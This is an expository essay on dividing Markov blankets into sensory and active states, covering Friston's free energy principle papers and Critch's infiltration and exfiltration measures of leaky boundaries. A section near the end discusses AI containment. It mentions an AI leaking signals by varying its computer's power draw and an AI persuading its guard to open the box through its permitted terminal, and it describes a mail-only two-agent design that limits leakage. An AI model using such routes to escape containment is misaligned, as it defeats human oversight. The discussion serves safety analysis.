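# Splitting a Markov blanket into sensory and active states as a model of agency

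## Background: screening off, influence over time, and the four kinds of state

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988 for networks of uncertain quantities, to pick out the variables that matter when inferring a given one. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators later used the idea to define the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that the inside of a system with such a boundary will appear to model its surroundings and act on them, given some conditions on the system's long-run behaviour. This is an early version of the free energy principle, the claim that one can describe the inside of anything with a suitable blanket as inferring its outside.

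In this second use, the blanket consists of sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which the inside influences. They look like the interface between an agent and its environment, with observations coming in and actions going out. If the division is a feature of the system, a scientist could start from an unlabelled description of moving particles and work out where an agent stops and what counts as its senses. Otherwise, the scientist has added the agent to the description.

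### Screening off

Suppose we track three things about a single cell: whether sugar is plentiful outside (E), whether a receptor on the cell's surface is occupied (B), and whether an enzyme inside is active (M). Sugar is plentiful half the time. The receptor is occupied with probability 0.9 when sugar is plentiful and 0.1 when it is scarce. The enzyme is active with probability 0.8 when the receptor is occupied and 0.2 when the receptor is empty.

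Someone who can see only the enzyme learns something about the sugar. An active enzyme raises the probability of plentiful sugar from 0.5 to 0.74. But someone who already knows that the receptor is occupied puts that probability at 0.9, and news about the enzyme leaves it at 0.9. The receptor screens off the enzyme from the sugar. In symbols,

p(E, M | B) = p(E | B) p(M | B),

where the bar means "given". Statisticians call this conditional independence, and B is then a Markov blanket between E and M. (Many authors reserve "Markov boundary" for a blanket from which one can remove nothing.)

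Screening off is symmetric. The equation stays the same if E and M change places, so whatever shields the inside from the outside also shields the outside from the inside. The numbers above can also be generated backwards, starting from the enzyme. If the enzyme is active half the time, the receptor is occupied with probability 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the enzyme, and sugar is plentiful with probability 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the receptor, then every combination of the three occurs exactly as often as before. The receptor is a sensor in the first case and more like a pump in the second, but we could not tell which case holds from a table of frequencies, however large.

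Pearl worked with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its arrows never form a closed loop. Arrows run into each variable from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends, and a table lists each variable's probabilities given its parents' values. Multiplying the tables gives the joint probability of all the variables. A node's blanket consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents (its co-parents).

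The last group is easy to overlook. Suppose a signal inside the cell and a knock from a neighbouring cell can each shift the same filament, and the two are initially independent. If we know the filament has shifted, learning that there was no knock makes the signal more likely. So the knock belongs in the signal's blanket along with the filament.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues work through a network of twenty variables. The node they pick has a blanket of two parents, two children and two co-parents. When they pick one of the co-parents instead, they get a different blanket. They conclude that a blanket does not define what is inside and outside, because one must choose a node to count as internal before one can find the blanket.

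If we call the parents sensory and the children active, the co-parents fit neither label very well. The direction of the arrows also needs some justification other than the probabilities, because the two stories about the receptor have opposite arrows but identical probabilities.

### Influence over time

One natural justification is that changing the sugar changes what the receptor does next. To express this one needs a model of change, and most of the literature uses a stochastic differential equation:

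dx/dt = f(x) + ω.

Here x lists all the variables of the system. The drift f(x) is the average rate of change when the system is in state x (papers on the free energy principle usually call it the "flow"), and ω is random noise. In the simplest case the drift is linear, and with each variable measured from its average the equation becomes

dx/dt = Jx + ω.

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix J is the direct effect of variable j on the rate of change of variable i, so a zero means that j has no direct influence on i. The noise has covariance 2Γ, where Γ is also a matrix. Authors usually take Γ to be diagonal, so that the noise in different variables is uncorrelated.

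One can draw an influence graph from J. *On the Lasso for Graphical Continuous Lyapunov Models* (2022), a statistical study of how to estimate such matrices from data, draws an arrow from one variable to another exactly when the corresponding entry is not zero.

Left to run, many such systems settle down statistically. The variables keep moving, but the probability of finding the system in any given region stops changing. The resulting distribution is the stationary density. For a linear system it exists when every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part, which means roughly that disturbances die away. It is then Gaussian, and its covariance matrix Σ solves the Lyapunov equation

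JΣ + ΣJᵀ = −2Γ.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) chose systems of this kind as a test bed because one can calculate nearly everything about them exactly.

Screening off has a simple form in the Gaussian case. Write H for the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ. The density is

p(x) ∝ exp(−½ xᵀHx),

and the exponent, multiplied out, is a sum of terms, each containing a product of two variables and the matching entry of H. If the entries that link E to M are all zero, no term contains both. Fix the values of the remaining variables, and the density splits into one factor that involves only E and another that involves only M. That is conditional independence. The converse holds too, so a zero in the inverse covariance matrix means that two variables are independent given all the others. A zero in Σ itself has another meaning,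 namely that the two are independent with nothing given.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, use this fact to state the blanket condition as a block of zeros in H and the condition on influences as blocks of zeros in J. It helps to keep the two matrices separate, since verbal accounts of the theory often switch between them. For non-Gaussian densities, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, replace the entry of H with the second derivative of −ln p with respect to the two variables, and this derivative must be zero at every point.

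### Why an influence graph is not a Bayesian network

Both kinds of graph have arrows, and a reader who knows Bayesian networks will be inclined to find a blanket in an influence graph in the same way, by collecting parents, children and co-parents. This does not work in general, and three variables are enough to show it. Let the outside influence the blanket and the blanket influence the inside, with nothing running back:

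dE/dt = −E + noise
dB/dt = E − B + noise
dM/dt = B − M + noise

Take all three noises to be of equal strength, with Γ the identity matrix. In a Bayesian network with the arrows E → B → M, B would screen off E from M exactly. Here the Lyapunov equation gives a covariance of 1/4 between E and M, 1/2 between E and B, and 7/8 between B and M, and a variance of 3/2 for B. The covariance that remains between E and M given B is

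1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8) ÷ 3/2 = −1/24.

It is small but not zero, because the inside responds to what the blanket was doing a moment ago, and the blanket's present value is an imperfect record of that. The sign is negative because if M is high for the present value of B, then B was probably higher in the recent past and has since fallen, which suggests that E is not pushing it up now.

Boege, Drton and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions*, determine which independences hold in the stationary density for every system with a given influence graph, whatever the exact form of the drift, assuming separate noise in each variable. All of these independences derive from pairs of variables with no common ancestor, where a variable's ancestors are itself and every variable from which a path of arrows leads to it. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path guarantees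 no further independence. They write that this "radically differs" from the rule for Bayesian networks, and for a chain of any length they construct systems whose two ends stay dependent given everything in between. Particular strengths of influence can still produce screening off, but the graph alone does not guarantee it.

Influence graphs and Bayesian networks also differ in whether they allow loops. A cell's surroundings affect its receptors, the receptors affect its chemistry, the chemistry moves the cell, and the movement changes its surroundings. An influence graph can contain this loop, but a Bayesian network cannot, because with a directed cycle the joint probability no longer factors into one table per variable given its parents. Bruineberg and colleagues note that one can unroll the loop by giving each variable a time index, so that the receptor now and the receptor a moment later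 become separate nodes. The result is a Bayesian network, but a blanket in it is made of values at particular moments, possibly including past ones, and may differ from a blanket made of present values.

The stationary density also leaves the direction of influence open, just as the table of frequencies did for sugar and enzyme. For a linear system one can write

J = (Q − Γ)H,

where Q is antisymmetric (transposing it reverses its sign). The part of the drift that contains Q is the solenoidal flow: motion that circulates along lines of equal probability and keeps the system out of equilibrium. Any antisymmetric Q gives the same stationary density. Setting Q to zero in the three-variable example produces a system in which each variable directly influences both of the others, E and M included, and in which every influence is matched by an equal one in return. Snapshots of it are statistically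 identical to snapshots of the one-way chain. Recordings over time would tell them apart.

### The four kinds of state

The proposal to split the blanket sorts all of a system's variables into four groups: external states E, sensory states S, active states A and internal states M. S and A together form the blanket, which the examples above called B. Friston and colleagues illustrate the groups with a single-celled organism. Its internal states are those of the cell's interior, its sensory states are those of the surface membrane, and its active states include those of the actin filaments, protein fibres under the membrane that push and pull on it. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* divides the cell in nearly the same way, with the membrane's receptors and the actin filaments together forming the blanket. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics*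 treats sensory receptors and muscles as the blanket of a brain.

The symbols vary from paper to paper, which makes the literature harder to compare. A separate line of work on "boundaries" uses V (viscera) for the inside and P (passive) for the sensory side.

| Source | External (E) | Sensory (S) | Active (A) | Internal (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biehl and colleagues | ψ | s | a | λ |
| Friston and colleagues | η | s | a | μ |
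| Aguilera and colleagues | y | s | a | x |
| Bruineberg and colleagues | φ | s | a | μ |
| *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* | Ψ | S | A | Λ |
| Work on boundaries | E | P | A | V |

The matrix of influences is J in this report but M in the papers by Biehl and colleagues and by Boege and colleagues.

The labels seem obvious for a cell because biologists already know what receptors and filaments do, but they are harder to assign in a system about which nobody knows this in advance. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, defines the blanket as the states that make internal and external states conditionally independent. He then divides it into active states, which external states do not influence, and sensory states, which internal states do not influence. He grants that this "may sound a bit arbitrary" and defends it as the least one needs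 in order to speak of things at all. But the division does not follow from conditional independence, because independence is symmetric and influence is not.

Dividing a blanket into a sensory side and an active side requires additional information, which the system itself may or may not determine. That information might be the pattern of zeros in J, or something computed from how well each side's past predicts the other's future. It might also be a choice made by whoever builds the model, as when an engineer specifies what a robot observes and what it controls.

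## First view: the system's own dynamics fix the split

Friston and his collaborators hold that a system's equations of motion determine which boundary states are sensory and which are active. The labels follow from a full account of which variables directly influence which, together with a choice of which ones to count as internal. A boundary variable is sensory or active because of what influences it, whether it is a receptor, a voltage or the position of a molecule. The names come from biology, but on this view the distinction would hold even in a system that nobody had ever thought of as alive.

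### From a simulated soup to a general definition

In *Life as we know it*, Friston starts from forces that act only over short distances. Two parts of a system that are too far apart to influence each other directly can interact only through what lies between them, and he takes these intervening parts to form a Markov blanket. He concludes that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces are short-range. He then classes blanket states as sensory if they are "children of external states", meaning that external states directly influence them, and as active otherwise.

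Friston also writes that internal states do not influence sensory states, but his rule does not guarantee this. A boundary variable influenced by both internal and external states counts as sensory under the rule, because it is a child of the external states. Later papers made the absence of internal influence on sensory states part of the definition.

To show that such a structure can arise without anyone designing it, Friston simulated what he calls a primordial soup. It contained 128 small subsystems, each with a position and some chemistry-like variables, and they affected one another's chemistry only at close range. He ran the soup for 2,048 seconds of simulated time and treated the eight most densely interconnected subsystems as internal. He then used the graph of influences to find their blanket, and sorted its members into sensory and active by whether external subsystems influenced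 them. The active subsystems supported the sensory ones, much as a cell's filaments support its membrane. When he stopped the active, the sensory or the internal subsystems from influencing their neighbours, the cluster fell apart over the next 512 seconds, while an untouched copy kept its shape.

This is weaker evidence for the split than it looks. If one subsystem is close enough to influence a second, the second is also close enough to influence the first. One-way chemical influences exist in the soup only because Friston picked a third of the subsystems at random and prevented them from influencing any others. The subsystems also attract each other only when their chemistry is synchronized, so cutting the chemical links of any part of the cluster would probably loosen the cluster, however that part was labelled. And he found the blanket by collecting parents, children and co-parents,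 which does not guarantee screening off in an influence graph.

In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston keeps the rule about children and applies it far beyond cells. He calls the internal states together with their blanket a "particle", which can contain other particles. From far enough away, a planet can be described by a few averages over its surface. Closer up there are cities, then commuters, then their brains, then neurons, each with its own blanket. "Sensory" and "active" therefore cannot name kinds of material. Friston also draws a diagram of the four groups of states with certain arrows left out, and these missing arrows became central to the definition.

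### The four drift equations

Friston and colleagues turn the diagram into equations in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*:

dE/dt = f_E(E, S, A) + ω_E
dS/dt = f_S(E, S, A) + ω_S
dA/dt = f_A(S, A, M) + ω_A
dM/dt = f_M(S, A, M) + ω_M

Each f is the drift of one group of states, and the brackets list everything it may depend on. The four noise terms are mutually independent, because otherwise a single shock could affect the internal and external states at once and link them without passing through the blanket.

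Each equation leaves out one group, so four of the sixteen possible influences are missing:

| Direct influence | from E | from S | from A | from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on E | allowed | allowed | allowed | none |
| on S | allowed | allowed | allowed | none |
| on A | none | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| on M | none | allowed | allowed | allowed |

For the cell, the gap in the first row means that the enzyme can change the sugar outside only through something on the boundary. In the second row, the gap means that the enzyme cannot directly set the state of the cell's receptors. In the third, the surroundings cannot move the filaments directly, though they may press on the membrane, which presses on the filaments. In the last, sugar can affect the enzyme only through the boundary.

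Despite their names, the equations allow sensory states to influence the outside directly and active states to influence the inside directly. Friston and colleagues accept that this means one can act on the world through one's sense organs, because muscles and filaments lie beneath skin or membrane, and much of their effect on the world passes through that surface. Sensory and active states may also influence each other. So a boundary state is sensory if the inside does not directly influence it, and active if the outside does not.

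A model of two connected neurons shows how much one can read off from equations of this kind. Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues (2020), in *Markov blankets in the brain*, describe each neuron by a conductance (how readily current crosses its membrane) and a voltage:

dE/dt = [c₁σ(A) − 2E − S/τ] / τ
dS/dt = E
dA/dt = M
dM/dt = [c₂σ(S) − 2M − A/τ] / τ

E and S are the conductance and voltage of the sending neuron, and M and A are those of the receiving neuron. The function σ converts a voltage into a firing rate, τ is a time constant, and c₁ and c₂ are connection strengths.

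Even if the variable names were scrambled, we could work out the split from these equations once we were told that the receiving neuron's conductance is internal. That conductance directly influences only one other variable, its own cell's voltage, so that voltage must be active. The sending neuron's conductance has no direct link with the internal variable in either direction, so it can be external. It drives the sending neuron's voltage, which must therefore be sensory. Neuroscientists use such equations to interpret recordings of brain activity, and the equations had this pattern before anyone looked for Markov blankets in them.

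The receiving neuron's sensory state is a voltage in a different cell, so the blanket does not coincide with the cell's membrane, where one would draw it by hand. Hipólito and colleagues also apply the labels to the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of how a nerve cell fires when an experimenter injects current into it. In that model, the injected current is sensory, the membrane potential is active, the ion channels are internal, and the electrophysiologist is the external state.

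We had to choose which side to call internal. If we call the sending neuron's conductance internal instead, E and M trade places, S and A trade places, and the equations keep the same form. The dynamics determine which boundary variables each side can change, but not which side is the agent.

### Three published definitions

Friston and his collaborators have distinguished sensory from active states in three ways, which they present as versions of one idea.

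Under Friston's rule, the oldest, once the blanket has been found, a blanket state is sensory if external states influence it (making it their child) and active if they do not. Hipólito and colleagues instead call the parents of internal states sensory, and call the internal states' children and the co-parents of those children active. A co-parent that external states influence is therefore active under their rule but sensory under Friston's. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* gives a still looser rule, in which external states cause sensory states and internal states cause active ones, so a state caused by both could be classed as either.

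In the one-way influence pattern, external states influence only themselves and sensory states, and internal states influence only themselves and active states. Friston and colleagues call this "perhaps the simplest definition", and the four drift equations express it. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* uses nearly the same wording and defines the blanket by two absent connections, from internal to sensory states and from external to active states.

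*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* also gives a definition by nested boundaries, which uses the stationary density and its matrix H, whose zeros mark conditional independence, but no arrows. A is the smallest set of states that non-zero entries of H link to the internal states, M. S is the boundary of A and M together, found in the same way, and E is everything else. The four groups form nested layers with M at the core, and a state is active because it is in the layer next to M.

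H is symmetric, so linking this definition to the direction of influence requires an argument. Friston and colleagues argue that if one state does not influence another, the matching entry of H is zero. They assume that non-zero terms do not happen to cancel, and they place conditions on the solenoidal flow. How often the three definitions pick out the same states therefore depends on how often real systems meet these conditions.

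### Why the blanket needs two kinds of state

A Markov blanket can screen off internal states from external ones without being split into sensory and active states. Friston and colleagues say in a footnote that they split it because this is the smallest division that allows directed influence between the blanket and the states on either side of it.

Suppose a blanket consists of a single variable that influences both sides and is influenced by both. These influences don't identify it as an input or an output. Removing the inside's influence on it would stop the inside from affecting the outside, and removing the outside's influence on it would stop the outside from affecting the inside. With two variables, effects can still travel both ways even if the inside can't directly influence one and the outside can't directly influence the other.

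This shows that one needs two kinds of state if influences on the boundary are one-way, but not that they are one-way. The air cools a patch of skin and the blood beneath warms it, so the patch's temperature fits neither the equation for S nor the equation for A. A modeller could restore the one-way pattern by adding a variable in between, such as the temperature of the vessel walls, and counting it as active, but then the split depends on how finely the modeller describes the boundary. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025), who also work within the free energy principle, leave the blanket undivided in their general theory and treat the division into sensory and active states as a simple case that some systems allow.

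### Autonomous states, perception and action

A and M depend on the same things: S, A and M. In his 2019 monograph Friston groups them as the "autonomous" states, because external states do not directly influence either. If we write α for A and M together, the last two drift equations become one:

dα/dt = f_α(S, α) + ω_α.

Someone who knows the sensory states needs no further information about the outside to work out the average motion of α.

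This grouping brings action into the free energy principle. At a stationary density, a system's average motion, apart from the solenoidal flow, climbs towards more probable states. The drift of the autonomous states does not depend on E, so what they climb is p(S, A, M), the probability of the particle's own states. Put the other way round, they descend −ln p(S, A, M), which Friston calls the surprisal. Now let each internal state stand for a probability distribution q over the external states. The free energy is

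F(S, A, M) = −ln p(S, A, M) + D[q(E) ‖ p(E | S, A, M)],

where D measures how far q is from the correct distribution and is never negative. Friston and colleagues define q so that D is zero for the most likely internal state, and there descending the surprisal is the same as descending F. One can then describe the motion of M as perception, which keeps q accurate, and the motion of A as action, which brings the particle into less surprising states. With an undivided blanket only the description of M would be available, because the drift of the blanket states could depend on E.

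*Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) simulates this kind of action in a linear system that starts from an improbable sensory state. The active state rises, pushing the sensory state down, then overshoots and follows it with a slight delay until both settle near their usual values. The equations match a standard form of engineering control, in which a controller responds to how far a quantity is from its target. But Da Costa and colleagues define their blanket on the stationary density, which does not show how states influence each other, and they introduce the two halves by example, as receptors and muscles, so the split is an extra assumption in their derivation.

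### From states to paths

The arguments so far rely on a stationary density, and it is not obvious that a growing or ageing organism has one. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* already offered a way to avoid this problem by considering whole paths, the courses that variables take over time, instead of momentary states. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) builds the theory on paths from the start and assumes no steady state. Its blanket condition is that the path of M and the path of E are independent given the paths of S and A. The four drift equations are unchanged. *Path integrals* also classifies particles into types, and *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) extends this classification, again in terms of paths.

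Other members of the group followed. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, revisits the 2021 work and writes that "the proper way to define a boundary" is a Markov blanket over trajectories. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, present the path version as the most general form of the principle and the version with a stationary density as a more restrictive branch. They treat the missing influences as the starting point for everything else. Some critics doubt that Markov blankets are common. The journal version, *On Bayesian mechanics*, replies that nearly all physical systems have them, provided that blankets are defined through the four-way partition.

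The move to paths changes which of the three definitions matters. Nested boundaries require H, which comes from the stationary density. If we no longer assume such a density, only the influences remain, and the one-way influence pattern becomes the definition. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) states the definition in this form.

The move also weakens the link between the split and screening off. Beck and Ramstead obtain independent paths from three equations that don't mention sensory or active states: the outside depends on itself and the blanket, the inside depends on itself and the blanket, and the blanket may depend on everything. If that is right, the labels are not needed to separate the inside from the outside, and their only basis is the two further gaps in the table, from M to S and from E to A.

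Beck and Ramstead also let the blanket move, so the same molecule can be external at one moment, part of the boundary at the next, and internal after that. Friston had written in 2013 that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the flux of gas molecules destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm correctly labels the parts of a simulated burning fuse.

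Some recent papers have not adopted the change. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a physics review, still divides the blanket at a steady state. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) renames the active states "control" states and requires independence given the values of S and A, with no mention of paths. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), which tests a blanket condition on simulated chemical spots that copy themselves, also introduces the blanket through states. It adds that critics distinguish this statistical blanket from Friston's, which also constrains the flow of influence.

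Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, change the labels the most. They use three processes, called external, observable and autonomous. For a human being, the eyes and skin are observable, while the muscles and the nervous system are both autonomous, so A and M merge. They define autonomous states as those over which the agent has agency, and observable states as those over which it has none. Applying this definition requires already knowing what the agent controls, whereas Friston's 2013 rule required knowing only which states the outside influences.

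## Second view: a boundary is a pair of one-way channels that can leak

Friston's drift equations require four direct influences to be exactly zero, and few real boundaries meet this requirement. Chris Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, mentions as examples of leaks viruses that infect us in ways we can't prevent and brain waves that spread into the space around our heads. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, requires the same four influences only to be nearly absent, and he measures how much information gets through in each direction. He calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

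After finishing his second draft, Critch found a nearly identical diagram in a 2022 textbook that Friston co-wrote. He had found Friston's own papers "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, so he built his version from Pearl's causal graphs. He also rejects the idea that living things minimise surprise. He argues that many organisms settle for good enough, and that they persist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers.

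### From a Markov chain to four groups of states

Critch treats time as a series of steps. W is the complete state of the world at one step, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state W′. The world is then a Markov chain, meaning that once we know the present state, knowing the past doesn't help us predict the future.

He divides W into the environment (E), the boundary and the "viscera" (M), his word for the inside. He then divides the boundary into a passive part (S), which the environment mostly controls, and an active part (A), which the viscera mostly control. The four parts together determine W exactly, so the division loses no information. Each part is a function of the world's state, so none of them has to be a fixed region of space.

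The diagram for this view shows the four variables at one step and the same four at the next, marked with a prime, with an arrow wherever an earlier variable directly influences a later one. At a perfect boundary, four arrows are missing: E to M′, E to A′, M to E′ and M to S′. The same four influences are missing from the drift equations.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

To grade a boundary that is less than perfect, Critch uses conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the average number of bits that Y tells us about X if we already know Z. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. His two measures are

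infiltration = Agg I(M′, A′; E | S, A, M)
exfiltration = Agg I(E′, S′; M | E, S, A),

where Agg combines the values for all time steps into one number, for instance by taking their average or their maximum.

Infiltration is influence from the outside that bypasses the sensory states. It is present if an observer who knows the system's current state (S, A and M) could better predict its next internal and active states by also learning E. Exfiltration is influence from the inside that bypasses the active states. It is present if learning M would help an observer who already knows E, S and A predict the next external and sensory states.

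The choice of Agg can matter a lot. A box that leaks nothing for 999 steps and one bit on the thousandth has an average leak of 0.001 bits per step and a maximum of 1. The maximum is the better measure if the box is meant to contain something dangerous.

When both measures are zero, the leak is zero at every step, and so

p(M′, A′ | E, S, A, M) = p(M′, A′ | S, A, M)
p(E′, S′ | E, S, A, M) = p(E′, S′ | E, S, A).

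The first equation means that E makes no difference to what M and A do next, which removes two of the four forbidden arrows. The second removes the other two. Critch calls this a perfect information boundary. Infiltration must be zero for a rule that takes only S, A and M as inputs to describe the system's behaviour without error, and exfiltration must be zero for a matching rule to do the same for the environment.

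A perfect boundary in this sense does not guarantee screening off. Suppose that at every step a single coin toss sets both M and E, while S and A stay fixed. The inside and the outside always match, and the boundary does not explain why. Yet both measures are zero, because the old value of one bit does not help predict the new value of the other. Critch's causal graph rules this case out by assuming that each variable has its own independent source of randomness, but the two measures do not test that assumption.

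### A leak in numbers

Let the inside be a single bit M and the outside a single bit E that a fair coin resets at every step. At each step, E overwrites M with probability 0.1; otherwise M keeps its value. S and A carry no information about either bit.

Suppose M is 0. An observer who can't see E reckons that M will be 1 at the next step with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The observer's uncertainty is H(0.05), where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability p. An observer who can see E does better. Half the time E is also 0, and M cannot change. The other half of the time M flips with probability 0.1. The average uncertainty is ½H(0.1), and the case where M is 1 works out the same way. So

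infiltration = H(0.05) − ½H(0.1) ≈ 0.286 − 0.234 = 0.052 bits per step.

Infiltration would be a full bit if the overwriting happened at every step, and about 0.005 bits if it happened with probability 0.01. Exfiltration is zero throughout, because the coin resets E whatever M is.

The number measures information, not harm, so it would be 0.052 whether the bit recorded the position of an unimportant molecule or the setting of an off switch.

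In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Gunnar Zarncke (2025) argues that all real boundaries leak and accepts any blanket whose leak stays below a tolerance ε. In simulations of simple agents with a strict tolerance, Zarncke's program merged agents that shared resources into a single agent. That result is reasonable given the program's task, but it means that ε affects how many agents the program finds.

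Zarncke also tests whether M′ and E′ are independent given S, A and M, which is a different condition from Critch's. This test detects the shared coin toss, which Critch's measures miss, but not the overwritten bit. The external bit is fresh at every step, so M′ and E′ are independent and the boundary passes the test even though it leaks 0.052 bits per step.

### Why the boundary has two parts

Lakin's version of the theory leaves the boundary undivided and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across it. That is enough for some purposes, but it can miss a leak. Suppose a robot's boundary consists of a camera and some motors, and a stranger with a radio transmitter takes control of the motors but leaves the processor and the camera alone. The processor is still affected only through the boundary, so there is no leak across the undivided blanket. Critch's measure does detect a leak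 because it includes A′, which is what the motors do next. The stranger's signal helps to predict A′ even for someone who knows the robot's full present state.

This matters to Critch because he wants to apply decision theory, which requires inputs and outputs. To work out what would have happened if the robot had turned left, we change the motor command and let everything else run as usual. The result tells us about a choice by the robot only if the robot normally produces the command.

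He has AI safety problems in mind and lists eight, including how to build a system that accepts correction, how to limit a system's side effects, and how to confine a system to a box from which it can affect the world only through a few restricted channels. The last of these, containment, fits his definition most directly. If an AI system is supposed to communicate only through a text terminal, the terminal is its active boundary. Sending signals by varying how much electricity its computer draws would be exfiltration.

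Critch considers boundaries more fundamental than preferences, partly because outsiders can observe boundaries. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, takes up this idea and suggests that being safe largely means that little infiltrates a person's boundary. An AI system could then respect people without first working out what they want.

One weakness of this proposal is that limiting infiltration and exfiltration doesn't limit what passes through the permitted channels. An AI system that uses its terminal to talk its guard into opening the box has zero exfiltration, because it used the terminal as intended. A commenter on Lakin's 2023 post objects that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses doesn't help much if the attacker is a superintelligence. David Dalrymple (davidad), an AI safety researcher who hopes to use boundaries in a large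 safety programme, concedes much of this in a reply to Lakin's 2024 post. He calls advertising "a weak point" of the concept and suggests that one might have to forbid superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

A less drastic remedy is to limit how much the channel can carry. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents, splits a research job between two agents that communicate only by mail. The first can read a project's private files but has no network connection, and the second can search the internet but has no access to the files. The first might request recent advances in some method, and the second would search and mail back a summary. Whatever the second agent sends out is meant to depend on the private files only through the first agent's mail, which is a screening-off condition. If that mail has a fixed length of k bytes, at most k bytes of private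 information can escape, however many searches the second agent runs. This guarantee holds only if the designers have counted or closed every other route between the two, including the timing and number of messages.

Dalrymple's other answers show how much harm the concept leaves out. Destroying all of a person's food sources would almost certainly not pierce their boundary, and withholding a cure from a dying person definitely would not. He therefore wants separate requirements for things like clean water and food. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he adds the case of a surgeon who cuts through a patient's skin to remove a tumour. This pierces a boundary but is a good thing, and a system that protected boundaries without exception would stop it.

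### States that both sides control

Scott Garrabrant, who developed a related theory of how to divide an agent from its environment, welcomed Critch's post but thought its split into active and passive parts was wrong, because some parts of a boundary seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. He would define the active part as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing out of the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing in from the environment, so the two could overlap.

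Critch replied that one can always force a clean division with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides the credit for a result among its contributors. Each feature of the boundary goes to whichever side controls it more. Garrabrant found this "a little too approximate".

I think Garrabrant has the stronger argument, at least where control is evenly shared. In the skin example, the air cools a patch of skin and the blood warms it. If we call the patch's temperature sensory, the blood's direct influence on it counts as exfiltration. If we call it active, the air's influence counts as infiltration. We can use the Shapley value to choose the label, but the boundary leaks under either one.

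Garrabrant and Dalrymple also object to Critch's treatment of time. Dalrymple calls a single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate" and would rather record only which events can influence which others. The length of a time step affects the result. If a step lasts a second, light can reach the eye and a signal can reach the brain within one step. The eye's state at the start of the step then doesn't account for what the brain does by the end, so ordinary seeing counts as infiltration. Shorter steps reduce the problem, but then the measure depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the eye or the brain.

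### Which histories count

Mutual information depends on how often things happen, so infiltration depends on a probability distribution over histories of the world. Suppose the external bit E in the earlier example is always 0. Once M is also 0, nothing changes, and infiltration is zero. But the mechanism that lets E overwrite M is still there, and it could change M if E ever became 1.

In principle, Critch's model determines which situations count. His W is the complete state of the world, and the transition rule and an initial distribution fix the probability of every history, including all the situations the system will really meet. But nobody has this distribution. In practice a modeller must choose which situations to include, and if the modeller leaves out the harsh ones, almost anything will look well bounded.

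We could instead intervene by setting E to 1. M would then change from 0 to 1 about one time in ten, whatever E usually does. Zarncke recognises that such experiments could establish the causal structure, and leaves them for later work. Dalrymple's definition of piercing a boundary already uses a counterfactual. He compares two models that divide the world into the same parts, one that forbids influences across the boundary and one that allows them. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse, relative to the second's, than they would have been without the action.

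Interventions reveal leaks such as an unlocked door, but someone still has to decide which interventions are realistic. If every intervention is allowed, nothing has a boundary, because a hammer can get through any skull. Deciding which interventions are realistic is close to deciding which histories are realistic.

### Can a blanket follow a moving agent?

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that, if correct, would rule out using Markov blankets to define agent boundaries. The argument uses a causal graph of the physical world, in which each node describes a small region of space at one moment. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these nodes, so it can enclose an agent that sits still or moves along a predictable path. But a grasshopper that jumps left or right depending on where a shadow falls will occupy different regions in different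 cases, so no fixed set of nodes encloses all of the grasshopper and nothing else.

Finding out which way it jumped doesn't help, Demski added, because a blanket is a fact about the model before we learn the value of any variable. A model could instead have a node for the agent at each moment, wherever it is, but that model would already contain "a node labeled 'you'", so we would no longer need a blanket to find the agent.

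John Wentworth, another researcher in this area, replied that the argument applies only to what he called structural blankets, sets of nodes that cut a graph in two. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is such a variable, even though the surface keeps moving. Demski accepted the point, added a note that the argument rested on an unnecessary assumption, and amended the title to say that the argument applies unless the blankets are "non-causal".

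Wentworth then partly took the other side. He suggested that we presumably need to know where the agent is before we can know which function of the world's state gives the surface temperature, so the simplest version of the theory is still missing something. Demski disagreed, arguing that we can know that surface temperature and lighting form a blanket without knowing where the surface is.

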